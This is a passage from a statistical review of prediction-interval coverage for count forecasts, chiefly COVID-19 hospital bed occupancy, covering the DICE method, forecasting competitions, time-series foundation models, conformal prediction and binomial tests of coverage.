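For the plug-in interval, the researchers drew a random forecast error, multiplied it by p̂F, and drew a Poisson count with the resulting mean. They repeated this 300 times and took the interval's limits from the simulated counts. For the bootstrap interval, they also simulated past forecast errors and patient counts, re-estimated all the parameters, and shifted the limits as in the perfect model.

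The unbiased model therefore widens the interval, while the biased model can also move it. "Biased" here describes the forecasts the model can handle, not the intervals it produces. If outcomes have averaged 80% of the forecast, the biased model centres the next interval near 80% of p̂F. This is a proportional version of recentring on past errors, and it too works only if the bias persists.

The extra width depends on the number of patients. With typical forecast errors of 11.5%, as in the study's synthetic data, an expected count of 20 patients has a variance of about 20 from chance and 5 from forecast error. Chance contributes more than forecast error below about 75 expected patients, so a small ICU would gain little from a better county forecast. Above that number, forecast error contributes more.

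The persistence parameter ρ has almost no effect on the plug-in interval, which uses the long-run distribution of errors even if yesterday's forecast was far too low. ρ affects the bootstrap interval more, because persistent errors make the estimates of bias and spread less certain.

### Coverage at the hospital

Each Monday, the researchers computed intervals for the hospital's patient counts on the following Monday. The coverage rates in their hospital results are all multiples of 10%, which suggests they made ten weekly forecasts. All three models used the same county forecasts, so the rows below differ in what each model assumes about those forecasts, not in how accurate they were.

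| Nominal coverage | Model | Acute, plug-in | Acute, bootstrap | ICU, plug-in | ICU, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Perfect | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | Unbiased | 60% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | Biased | 60% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | Perfect | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | Unbiased | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | Biased | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At the 95% level, acute plug-in intervals had 70% coverage, acute bootstrap intervals had 90% and both kinds of ICU interval had 100% under all three models. The acute intervals reached nominal coverage in only one of the 18 combinations of model, method and level, when the biased model's 90% bootstrap intervals contained 90% of outcomes.

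With the unbiased model, the 80% bootstrap intervals contained 70% of the acute counts, but the 90% intervals contained only 60%. A 90% interval normally contains the 80% interval for the same day, but the bootstrap correction rounds to whole beds, which can prevent this. For example, if the county total is perfectly forecast at 100 patients and the hospital expects 5% of them, after 50 days with the same average, the 80% plug-in interval is 2 to 8 and the 90% interval is 2 to 9. The correction changes the 80% interval to 1 to 9 and the 90% interval to 2 to 10. If one patient then occupies a bed, the 80% interval contains the outcome and the 90% interval misses it. Simulation error could have the same effect, because with only 300 simulated counts, each limit has a random error of roughly half a bed when the mean is 20.

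The hospital's managers received the intervals from the perfect model. They cared mainly about the upper limit, which stayed below the level they thought they could handle without cancelling operations. They didn't cancel any, and Yang and colleagues report that this was the right decision. An interval with poor coverage can still support a correct decision of this kind, as long as demand stays well below capacity.

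### Coverage on synthetic data

The researchers also created two synthetic examples of 100 days each and measured coverage over the last 60. In the first, the county mean follows a standard epidemic model that starts with 5 infected people in a population of 1,000, with an infection rate of 0.2 and a recovery rate of 0.1 a day. On average, the hospital has 14% of the county's patients in acute care and 5% in the ICU. If the county mean equals the number of people infected, it peaks at about 160, and the hospital's expected counts peak at about 22 acute and 8 ICU patients.

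In the second example, the county mean varies randomly from day to day. It lies between 100 and 150 for the first 20 days, between 20 and 100 for the next 30, and between 100 and 200 for the last 50. The hospital expects half the county's patients in acute care and a fifth in the ICU.

The researchers generated the patient counts once for each example and used the same counts for all three models, changing only the forecasts. The perfect model received perfect forecasts, the unbiased model received forecasts whose errors satisfied its assumptions, and the biased model received forecasts with a small bias.

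First example, with the epidemic curve:

| Nominal coverage | Model | Acute, plug-in | Acute, bootstrap | ICU, plug-in | ICU, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Perfect | 87% | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 80% | Unbiased | 87% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| 80% | Biased | 95% | 97% | 87% | 87% |
| 90% | Perfect | 95% | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| 90% | Unbiased | 97% | 98% | 90% | 92% |
| 90% | Biased | 95% | 98% | 92% | 97% |

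Second example, with random jumps:

| Nominal coverage | Model | Acute, plug-in | Acute, bootstrap | ICU, plug-in | ICU, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Perfect | 78% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| 80% | Unbiased | 77% | 80% | 72% | 75% |
| 80% | Biased | 77% | 83% | 78% | 87% |
| 90% | Perfect | 92% | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| 90% | Unbiased | 90% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 90% | Biased | 87% | 90% | 88% | 90% |

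At the 95% level, the plug-in intervals covered 92–100% of outcomes in the first example and 90–93% in the second. The bootstrap intervals covered 97–100% in the first and 93–98% in the second.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DICE is well calibrated on both real and synthetic data, arguing that its intervals contain about the expected share of outcomes and narrow as uncertainty is removed from the inputs. The synthetic results give some support to the claim about coverage. Averaged over the three models and two types of bed, the 80% plug-in intervals covered 88% of outcomes in the first example and 77% in the second, and the bootstrap intervals covered 89% and 82%. The hospital's acute care results fit the claim much less well.

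Nominal coverage is the wrong target for these intervals because, even if every assumption held, the plug-in intervals would usually cover more than the nominal share of outcomes, and the bootstrap intervals would cover even more.

### Why whole-number intervals cover too much

As in the clinical-trial simulations, rounding to whole numbers raises coverage, and raises it more when counts are small. For a Poisson mean of 5, the method gives an 80% interval of 2 to 8, which covers 89% of outcomes. An interval of 2 to 7 would cover 83%, but it would leave 13% of outcomes above the upper limit, more than the 10% the method allows.

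The next table shows the exact coverage of these intervals when the forecaster knows the mean.

| Poisson mean | 80% interval | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–4 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 2–8 | 89.1% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 6–14 | 84.9% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 14–26 | 85.6% | 92.7% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 41–59 | 82.2% | 91.0% | 95.3% |

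The excess coverage comes from the outcomes at the two limits. On average, about half the probability of each of these outcomes is excess, so the total excess is roughly φ(z) divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% interval, this is about 8 percentage points at a mean of 5, 4 points at 20 and 2 points at 100. The excess does not fall steadily as the mean grows, because the limits jump at particular values of the mean. For example, coverage is slightly higher at a mean of 20 than at 10.

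These figures help explain why coverage was higher in the first synthetic example than in the second. The first has at most about 8 expected ICU patients, so coverage in the high 80s is normal for an 80% interval. In the second, most of the acute means lie between 50 and 100, where rounding adds only two or three percentage points to coverage.

More data cannot remove this excess. Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, give an example with an air-quality scale from 0 to 5. The set {0, 1, 2} has a probability of 89%, {0, 1, 2, 3} has 98%, and no other set of values has exactly 95%. They propose that the forecaster instead first choose a set of outcomes that matters and then estimate its probability, with a confidence interval.

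This would suit a hospital that has to act at fixed thresholds. Yang and colleagues describe a manager who can take 20 COVID-19 patients with existing capacity, needs extra staff for 21 to 30, and must also cancel procedures above 30. If the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, the chance of more than 20 patients is 44% and the chance of more than 30 is 1.4%. An 80% interval of 14 to 26 gives the manager neither probability.

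A tester can also compare observed coverage with the interval's probability under the fitted model instead of its nominal level. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) does this because it finds above-nominal coverage for weekly disease counts, which it attributes largely to whole-number limits. On several data sets, observed coverage differs from that probability by less than three percentage points. By the same standard, the target for an 80% interval of 2 to 8 would be 89%, its probability under the fitted model.

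A third option is to change how hits are counted. *Bayesian Multiresolution Modeling of Georeferenced Data* (Paige, 2020) uses "fuzzy coverage", which gives partial credit to outcomes on the limits. For a Poisson mean of 5, an outcome of 2 would count as 0.29 of a hit and an outcome of 8 as 0.51. Outcomes from 3 to 7 would count in full, and average coverage would be exactly 80%.

Some prediction intervals for counts can cover too little. Wang (2008), in *Coverage probability of prediction intervals for discrete random variables*, calculated the coverage of a widely used Poisson interval based on a normal approximation. Wang considered event rates between 0 and 1 per unit of time, with a past record three times as long as the prediction period. The nominal 95% interval had an average coverage of 94.3% over these rates, but only 88.2% at the worst one. DICE avoids this problem because it takes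 its limits directly from the Poisson distribution, or from simulated counts, and rounds outwards.

### The confidence requirement widens the intervals again

The bootstrap adds a second, deliberate source of over-coverage. In the example with 20 expected acute patients, the plug-in interval of 14 to 26 covers 85.6% of outcomes and the bootstrap interval of 13 to 27 covers 91% if the estimated share is exactly right.

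The correction would be reasonable if the plug-in interval lost a lot of coverage from estimating the share. But with perfect forecasts, it loses very little. Estimating p raises the variance of the forecast error by a factor of 1 + v, where

v = (1 − p) × F / (total of past county counts).

If the county count is steady, F divided by the total is 1/n after n days. With 40 days of data, v is at most 0.025. The loss of coverage is approximately zφ(z)v, which at this maximum is 0.56 percentage points for an 80% interval, 0.42 for a 90% interval and 0.29 for a 95% interval. The loss is smaller if the hospital receives a large share of the county's patients. At p = 0.5, the 80% interval loses 0.28 points.

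The loss is larger when an epidemic is growing, because past counts are small compared with the count being predicted. On the first test day of the epidemic example, the 80% ICU interval would lose about 1.6 points. Over all 60 test days, the average loss is about half a point. It is smaller in the second example.

A plug-in interval for a count works well here. Tian and colleagues show that the plug-in method for Poisson counts succeeds in large samples only if the past record is much larger than the quantity to be predicted. Forty days of county records easily meet this condition for predicting one day at the hospital, whereas the single year of records in the product-failure example does not.

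In the perfect model, the bootstrap adds about five points of coverage to the example interval to guard against an average loss of about half a point. Most of the increase comes from rounding to whole beds and requiring 95% confidence. In the synthetic results at the 80% level, the bootstrap raised coverage by 0 to 2 points in the first example and 0 to 9 points in the second. These differences do not measure how much coverage a forecaster loses by ignoring parameter error.

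Estimating the share would introduce more error at a real hospital. The synthetic data contain a fresh draw of patients every day, but the hospital's records count occupied beds. A patient who stays for ten days appears in ten daily counts, so 40 days of records contain much less information than 40 independent samples. If stays last ten days on average and end at a constant daily rate, the variance of the estimated share is about 15 times as large as the formula above gives. The bootstrap also draws fresh patients for each day, so it understates this uncertainty. The share itself may also change, for example if nearby hospitals fill up. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover a region that is running out of beds.

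The Poisson assumption may also make the intervals too narrow. Patients from the same household or nursing home can arrive together, which makes counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data and their application*, simulated counts with up to five times the Poisson variance. Coverage of standard control limits that assume Poisson variation fell as low as 58%, against a nominal 95%. Bootstrap-calibrated intervals that estimated the extra variation came close to nominal coverage, even with five past groups of observations.

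DICE allows for some extra variation through its lognormal errors, but it estimates those errors from county counts. An outbreak at a nursing home next to the hospital might barely change the county total while filling several of the hospital's beds. Such an outbreak or a shifting share could have contributed to the low acute coverage at the hospital, but the published results cannot separate these causes from errors in the county forecast.

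### How large the simulated bias was

For the biased rows of the synthetic tables, Yang and colleagues set μ = 0, ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01. The log error Y then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01/(1 − 0.25) = 0.0133. Its standard deviation is 0.115, so a typical forecast is about 11.5% too high or too low. The average ratio of outcome to forecast is

exp(0.0133/2) = 1.0067,

which makes the bias 0.67%. The unbiased simulation used the same ρ and σ² but set μ to −0.0033, which brings the average ratio to exactly 1.

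For a hospital that expects 20 acute patients, a bias of 0.67% is about an eighth of a patient. Even with 100 expected patients, the top of the range in the second example, the bias is two-thirds of a patient, while chance and forecast error together produce a standard deviation of about 15. Ignoring this bias would lower the coverage of an 80% interval by less than 0.05 percentage points, according to the earlier formula for off-centre intervals.

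Whether a forecast counts as biased also depends on the measure of bias. Yang and colleagues call a forecast unbiased if outcome divided by forecast averages 1. Earlier sections measured bias as the average of forecast minus outcome. By that measure, the simulated "unbiased" forecasts are 1.3% too high on average and the "biased" ones are 0.67% too high. The order reverses because a varying ratio and its inverse cannot both average 1.

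The biased model also estimates the bias and corrects for it. With 40 days of data and these persistent errors, the estimated correction has a standard error of about 3%, nearly five times the bias, so in this simulation the correction adds more error than it removes. Any difference in coverage between the biased and unbiased rows comes mainly from the extra estimated parameter and from chance, because the biases are almost the same.

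Measuring the harm from bias requires giving clearly biased forecasts to a model that does not allow for bias, and neither synthetic example does this. Suppose the hospital should expect 50 acute patients, but the county forecast is 20% too high and the forecaster uses the perfect model. The 80% plug-in interval would run from 50 to 70 and contain only about 52% of outcomes, compared with 82% for the correct interval of 41 to 59. The biased model could recover most of the lost coverage if the forecasts had been 20% too high throughout the past 40 days. At the hospital, all three models received the same real forecasts, but the article does not report how biased they were.

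## Coverage on real data in competitions, hospitals and epidemics

Ten weekly forecasts from one hospital give little evidence of how prediction intervals perform in use. Much larger records exist, from competitions with thousands of series to hospitals that issued a forecast every day of an epidemic. In all of them the true model is unknown, and the forecast errors combine chance variation, parameter error, a wrong model and a changing process. A coverage rate from such a record reflects the total error that users faced but not how much each source contributed, because nobody can rerun an epidemic with the right model. Sometimes, though, the size or direction of the errors makes one explanation more likely than another.

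### Forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, the organisers publish a large collection of time series but hold back the end of each one, which entrants try to forecast. Statisticians have reused these collections for decades to test new methods.

The most quoted coverage figure comes from this kind of test. In the post republished by R-bloggers, Hyndman wrote that nominal 95% intervals may cover only 71% to 87% of held-out outcomes. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002) is the source of that range. Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from a weighted average of its past values, with more weight on recent ones. The paper supplied a statistical model for each version of the method, so that software could choose a version automatically and compute intervals for it. According to the abstract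 of the 2000 version, the test data came from the M-competition and the M3 competition, which contain 1,001 and 3,003 series. The forecasts run up to six years ahead for yearly series, eight quarters for quarterly ones and 18 months for monthly ones. The range describes one family of models, though later writers often quote it as if it applied to prediction intervals in general.

If forecast errors are normal and average zero, a 95% interval that covers 87% of outcomes is based on a standard deviation that is too small by a factor of 1.3. For 71% coverage, the factor is 1.85. Parameter error alone rarely causes shortfalls this large. In the earlier example of independent normal observations, a 95% plug-in interval covers 87% of outcomes when the planner has only six observations, and it still covers 77% with three.

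Parameter error matters more for a series with a trend, as in the earlier drift example. Hyndman's post gives a more extreme case, which forecasts 40 steps ahead from 50 simulated values. At the fortieth step, a 95% interval that ignores error in the estimated drift would cover only about 85% of outcomes, even if the forecaster knew the size of the random changes. But competition forecasts seldom reach that far ahead relative to the length of the record, so the lower end of the 71–87% range is probably due more to wrong models and series that change over time.

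The statistician Peter Ellis ran a similar check on all 3,003 M3 series for freerangestats.info. He compared automatic exponential smoothing (ETS), automatic ARIMA (another standard family of time-series models) and a combination of the two. The combination averages the two point forecasts. Its interval runs from the lower of the two lower limits to the higher of the two upper limits, so intervals of 41–59 and 46–66 become 41–66.

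| Method | 80% interval, formula | 80% interval, resampled errors | 95% interval, formula | 95% interval, resampled errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 75% | 72% | 90% | 88% |
| ARIMA | 74% | 70% | 88% | 86% |
| Combination | 83% | 80% | 94% | 92% |

These rates pool about 37,000 outcomes, so a gap of five points is too large to be due to chance. The combination comes closer to nominal coverage because its interval widens whenever the two models disagree, which allows for some of the uncertainty about the choice of model. No theorem guarantees that this extra width is the right amount. Ellis accepted the slight excess at the 80% level because he would rather an 80% interval contain 83% of outcomes than 77%.

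The resampled intervals, which Ellis called bootstrap intervals, had slightly lower coverage than the ones from formulas. They were computed without re-estimating the model, so this result is not evidence against a bootstrap that refits it.

Coverage in this test was also higher for series with longer forecast periods. Ellis suggested that further ahead, chance variation, which the intervals include, outweighs the error from a wrong model. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the length of the forecast period in the M3 data depends on the type of series. Yearly series have six steps and monthly series have 18, and yearly series usually have far fewer observations to fit. For a few series, none of the outcomes fell inside the intervals.

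Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, added the M-competition and 1,311 tourism series to the M3 data, for a total of 5,315 series. Coverage was again closer to nominal for data recorded more often. The ETS intervals reached nominal coverage for monthly and quarterly tourism series, but only for monthly series in the M3 data and for none of the groups in the M-competition. The combined intervals were too narrow for non-seasonal data in all three collections and too wide at the 80% level for seasonal data in two of them. Combining more models can also make the interval far too wide, because one poor model is enough to stretch it. A pooled rate such as 75% therefore depends partly on the mix of series in the collection, and a forecaster with yearly data should expect worse coverage.

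The organisers of the 2018 M4 competition asked entrants for point forecasts and 95% intervals on 100,000 series. They judged the intervals by the interval score, scaled so that it could be averaged across series in different units. The two entries with the most accurate point forecasts also had coverage close to 95%, and the organisers knew of no earlier methods that had done this. Both learned from many series at once.

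### Models pretrained on many series

Time-series foundation models take that idea further. They are neural networks that developers train on large collections of series from different fields, and users apply them to a new series without refitting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. It compared them with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each data set. The 419 series covered hourly reviews, daily shopping sales, daily crime, monthly patents, glucose readings every five minutes and heart rate every second, and the test included about 453,000 forecasts.

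The main measure was the probabilistic calibration error. For each of nine forecast percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, the researchers calculated the share of outcomes at or below it and how far that share was from the nominal share. The error is the average of these distances. It is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. The foundation models generally scored close to or below 0.05 and did better than both baselines, except on the patent data, where every method did poorly.

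An error of 0.05 can reduce an interval's coverage or leave it unchanged. An 80% interval, for example, runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If 15% of outcomes fall below the lower limit and 85% below the upper one, both percentiles are off by 0.05 and the interval covers 70%. If the shares are 15% and 95%, both are again off by 0.05, but the interval still covers 80%. Adler and colleagues therefore also averaged the gap between nominal and empirical coverage for central intervals at four levels from 20% to 80%, and found that the foundation models' intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide.

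All five models output percentiles directly, which is one likely reason for the good results. Training fits these percentiles to actual outcomes, so their spread reflects the whole forecast error on the training series. An ARIMA interval is usually calculated as if the chosen model were right. The advantage should shrink when a new series behaves unlike anything in the training collection.

Long forecasts can reintroduce an error much like that of a plug-in interval. A model that predicts a limited number of steps at a time has to base later forecasts on its earlier ones. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM feed their central forecast back in as if it were an observation, which discards the uncertainty accumulated so far. Moirai 2.0 continues from each forecast percentile separately, which preserves more of that uncertainty but takes more computation. Even so, calibration errors for the foundation models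 stayed close to or below 0.05 up to 64 steps ahead on several data sets.

The comparison is less reliable on the shopping data, which Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had in their training sets. Adler and colleagues believe that the other test data were new to all the models. Judging calibration by weighted quantile loss, a popular score, would have made ARIMA look like the best calibrated method on the glucose data, because that score also rewards accurate point forecasts.

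### Hospital beds in the Netherlands

Hospital datasets are much smaller than competition datasets, but their forecasts are designed for a particular decision. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units* covers four Dutch hospitals during the first wave of 2020. For each of 87 to 110 days, the researchers computed 95% intervals for occupancy one, two, three and five days ahead, using only the data available that day. They also computed intervals for the highest occupancy over the next three days.

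The method fits an S-shaped growth curve to the hospital's cumulative admissions and estimates lengths of stay from its records. It then simulates 1,000 possible futures and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the prediction interval. Every simulation uses the same fitted curve and estimated lengths of stay, so these are plug-in intervals.

| Hospital | ICU, daily count | ICU, three-day maximum | Ward, daily count | Ward, three-day maximum |
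|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden University Medical Centre | 90–96% | 84% | 57–67% | 21% |
| HagaZiekenhuis | 93–94% | 78% | 58–76% | 19% |
| Rijnstate | 97–99% | 81% | 70–80% | 40% |
| Elisabeth-TweeSteden Ziekenhuis | 90–97% | 78% | 72–84% | 28% |

The ranges for daily counts span the four horizons. Intensive care coverage was near nominal for daily counts and between 78% and 84% for the maximum, while ward coverage was far too low in every case.

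*Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units* attributes the ward shortfall mainly to the intervals leaving out uncertainty in the lengths of stay and the arrival rates. Most ward patients came directly from outside the hospital, and arrivals were the hardest part to predict. The intensive care results also suggest that arrivals were the bigger problem. When testing began, only five patients had left intensive care at HagaZiekenhuis and seven at Rijnstate, so the estimated lengths of stay there must have been very rough at first, yet daily coverage in those units was 93–99%.

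Bias reduced coverage further at some hospitals. At HagaZiekenhuis, the five-day-ahead ward forecasts were 3.0 patients too low on average, with a mean absolute error of 4.25 patients and coverage of 58%. If the errors were roughly normal and the intervals similar in width from day to day, removing the bias would have raised coverage only to about 69%. Most of the shortfall came from intervals that were too narrow. At Elisabeth-TweeSteden, the five-day bias was only 0.65 patients against a mean absolute error of 6.1, so narrow intervals must explain nearly all of the gap between the actual coverage of 72% and the nominal 95%.

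A bootstrap that refitted the growth curve would have widened these intervals without removing the bias. Whether they would then have been wide enough depends on how closely admissions followed such a curve. Intervals are too narrow both when the curve is poorly estimated and when it has the wrong shape, and the two problems can't be told apart from the coverage rates.

The low coverage for the three-day maximum is surprising, because the researchers describe those forecasts as very close to the outcomes. On the Leiden ward, the mean absolute error was only 1.3 patients, yet the 95% intervals covered 21% of outcomes. The maximum includes the day of the forecast, and much of the test period fell after the peak. When occupancy is falling, the maximum is often that day's count, so the interval may be only a bed or two wide and one unexpected admission can cause a miss. The paper's definition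 of the interval also excludes its upper limit. If the researchers counted hits that way, an outcome equal to the upper limit was a miss, which matters a great deal for such narrow intervals. A hospital may not mind being off by one bed, but intervals with such low coverage are not usable as 95% intervals.

### Epidemic forecasts several weeks ahead

*How New Mexico Leveraged a COVID-19 Case Forecasting Model* (Castro, Shelley and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 29 forecasts that extended further ahead, from one day to four weeks. The forecasts were dated between 1 September and 9 December 2020. Some were made in real time and others afterwards, with the data that would have been available at the time. They predicted the numbers of hospital beds, intensive care beds and ventilators in use, for the whole state and for five regions.

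| Outcome | Nominal coverage | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, all beds | 50% | 22% | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| State, all beds | 90% | 47% | 80% | 87% | 88% |
| State, intensive care | 50% | 21% | 31% | 45% | 52% |
| State, intensive care | 90% | 42% | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| State, ventilators | 50% | 13% | 15% | 32% | 39% |
| State, ventilators | 90% | 35% | 55% | 77% | 82% |
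| Regions, all beds | 50% | 27% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Regions, all beds | 90% | 54% | 69% | 70% | 60% |

At the state level, coverage improved with the horizon even though the forecasts became less accurate, so judging them by coverage alone would have favored the four-week forecasts. The mean absolute error of the central forecast for all beds rose from 82 in the first week to 210 in the fourth, but the intervals widened faster.

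The intervals may have started so narrow because of how they were built. The method takes an existing forecast of new cases, simulates hospital admissions and lengths of stay, and then multiplies every percentile by a scaling factor that brings the past week's forecasts into line with what happened. Castro and colleagues suspect that the case forecasts were overconfident. The scaling factor may also have contributed, because the method treats it as exact, just as a plug-in interval treats an estimated parameter. In the first week, the case forecasts add little spread of their own, so an error in the factor could easily shift the whole interval away from the actual outcome.

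The regional intervals stayed too narrow at every horizon. The model applied the statewide ratio of admissions to cases to every region, and hospitals sometimes diverted patients elsewhere, which affects a region's count more than the state's.

These 29 forecasts contain less information than 29 independent forecasts would. They span 100 days and each reaches four weeks ahead, so many share the same outcomes. A single event can also affect several forecasts at once. New Mexico's governor reimposed a strict lockdown on 13 November, and the forecast of 25 November was too high for all three outcomes, possibly because the lockdown's effect had not yet appeared in the data.

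The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides a much longer record. It collected forecasts from many teams, put them into a common format and combined them. Researchers evaluated its state-level case forecasts for one to four weeks ahead, from August 2020 to December 2021. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Parameter error is unlikely to explain such low coverage in all three growth phases. The forecasts were slow to follow changes in the epidemic.

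### Intervals built from past errors

Errors on new data already include every source of uncertainty, so a forecaster can set the interval width from those errors without modeling each source. Conformal prediction does this with the absolute errors from a calibration set, as described earlier. The percentile depends on the size of that set. With 336 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, the half-width is the 304th smallest absolute error. That rank is 90% of 337 (the calibration cases plus the new case), rounded up.

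This rank comes from a symmetry argument. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 337 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 304th. The argument holds for any model, though a bad one gets wide intervals. The assumption fails for time series whenever the process drifts.

The 2026 study of an emergency department in Madinah, Saudi Arabia, used conformal prediction for hourly arrivals. Its calibration set was the last 14 days of the training data, and its test set was the following 14 days, or 336 hours. The 90% intervals contained the actual number of arrivals in 307 of those hours (91.4%), and the 95% intervals did so in 316 (94.0%). The average widths were 15.5 and 17.8 patients, while arrivals in the test set averaged 17.1 an hour.

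Chance variation probably accounts for most of that width. If hourly arrivals follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 17, even a perfect forecast needs a 90% interval about 13.6 patients wide. The model therefore had little room to be badly wrong, and the size of its errors could hardly change much in two weeks. Conformal prediction works best under these conditions. If the model had already been fitted to those 14 days, the intervals would be slightly too narrow. *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* used 183 predictors and almost 7,000 hours of training data, so coverage would fall by only around one percentage point.

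Results were less steady for COVID-19 wards in Vancouver. *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning* (Johnson, Naik and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods at two hospitals from September 2020 to June 2021. It based its intervals on errors from a rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for some of these methods. ARIMAX is ARIMA with an outside variable, here either local case numbers or the share of tests that were positive. NARX is a neural network with the same kind of extra input.

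| Hospital and method | 1 day ahead | 3 days | 5 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Paul's, ARIMA | 99% | 94% | 94% | 88% | 90% |
| St. Paul's, ARIMAX | 99% | 94% | 95% | 85% | 86% |
| Vancouver General, ARIMA | 99% | 96% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Vancouver General, ARIMAX | 99% | 93% | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| Vancouver General, NARX | 98% | 95% | 85% | 79% | 64% |

Here coverage fell as the horizon grew, the opposite of the pattern in New Mexico, so there is no general rule about whether near or distant forecasts have more reliable intervals. At St. Paul's, ARIMA and ARIMAX lagged when the number of patients changed by more than ten in five days. Such a lag matters little for forecasts one day ahead but a lot for forecasts two weeks ahead.

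Johnson and colleagues also made ten weekly forecasts at each hospital, each for seven days ahead, following the design of the 2021 hospital study. They deliberately made the test hard by choosing volatile periods and reporting the one with the poorer accuracy for each hospital. ARIMA covered nine of the ten outcomes at both hospitals, while ARIMAX covered nine at St. Paul's and all ten at Vancouver General. Ten weeks are too few to show that coverage was better than in the longer record, although Johnson and colleagues call these rates excellent. An interval with a true coverage of 85%, the seven-day figure for both methods at Vancouver General, would contain at least nine of ten outcomes 54% of the time. ARIMAX's advantage over ARIMA at that hospital is also only a single week.

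For the longer record, the researchers chose the outside variables and their time lags from correlations over the same months that they used for testing. ARIMAX and NARX therefore used some information from the outcomes they were meant to predict, which a hospital using them in real time would not have.

Past errors were also a poor guide in Hong Kong. Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, forecast daily cases up to 14 days ahead by averaging the three models with the best recent accuracy. They assumed normal errors and estimated their standard deviation from a rolling window of recent residuals. For each model, they chose the shortest window whose 95% intervals covered at least 95% of the observed counts in the training period, February to May 2022.

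In the test period, July to December 2022, the 90% intervals covered 79.0% of case counts, and coverage declined with the horizon. If the errors were normal and unbiased, their true standard deviation was about 1.3 times what the intervals assumed. Part of the shortfall may come from choosing the shortest window that passed on the training data. This rule favours windows that passed partly by luck, and it leaves no margin for new conditions.

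Coverage was lower still, at 74.0%, for the effective reproductive number, the average number of people whom each case infects. This number can't be observed directly, so Xiong and colleagues compared their forecasts with estimates made after the wave had ended. The 74.0% therefore reflects errors in both the forecasts and the later estimates. They recommend recalibrating the intervals locally before use. The test months included gradual growth, a decline and a resurgence, but nothing like the surge of early 2022, when daily cases reached about 60,000. They warn that the forecasts may do worse in such an abrupt rise.

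## What a coverage table can and cannot establish

The records in the last section range from ten forecasts to 453,000, but a percentage alone doesn't show the number of forecasts. Seven hits in ten and 700 in 1,000 both appear as 70%. If misses are independent, seven hits in ten are compatible with true coverage from 35% to 93%, while 700 in 1,000 narrow the range to 67–73%.

### Testing ten weeks at one hospital

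Yang and colleagues reported hospital coverage rates that are all multiples of 10%, which implies ten weekly forecasts. Twenty would fit only if all 36 hit counts were even. The synthetic rates similarly each match a whole number of hits out of 60. For example, 43 of 60 rounds to 72% and 52 of 60 rounds to 87%.

If misses are independent and the true coverage is p, the number of hits X in n forecasts follows a binomial distribution:

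Pr(X = k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The exact binomial test uses this formula to find the probability that intervals with nominal coverage would do at least as badly as the observed ones. For six hits in ten, it adds the probabilities of zero to six hits, which gives 12% if the true coverage is 80% and 1.3% if it is 90%. A test for both too few and too many hits commonly doubles the smaller tail probability.

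The test also gives a range for the true coverage. An exact 95% interval contains every value of p that the doubled test would not reject at the 5% level. The table shows both calculations for the hit counts in the hospital study.

| Hits in ten | Exact 95% interval for true coverage | Chance of this few hits if coverage is 80% | If 90% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26–88% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
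| 7 | 35–93% | 32% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 55–99.7% | 89% | 65% | 40% |
| 10 | 69–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 80% plug-in intervals for acute care contained six of the ten outcomes under all three models, which could easily be bad luck. The results at the higher levels are harder to attribute to bad luck. The 90% plug-in intervals also contained six outcomes under the perfect and unbiased models, and the 95% intervals contained seven under all three. If the true coverage is 95%, the probability of seven or fewer is only 1.2%.

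An 80% target is also lenient, because the method's whole-number intervals should cover more than 80% of outcomes. If the hospital expected about 20 acute patients, correct 80% plug-in intervals would cover about 86% of outcomes, and the chance of six or fewer hits would fall from 12% to 4%. The chance would be 1% for the bootstrap interval in the earlier example, which covers 91%.

However, the 18 acute rates all come from the same ten Mondays, so they are not independent evidence. A week with an unexpected rise in patients can produce a miss in every cell of the table. The results give fair evidence that the higher-level plug-in intervals were too narrow during those weeks, but they don't show how the method would perform in another wave.

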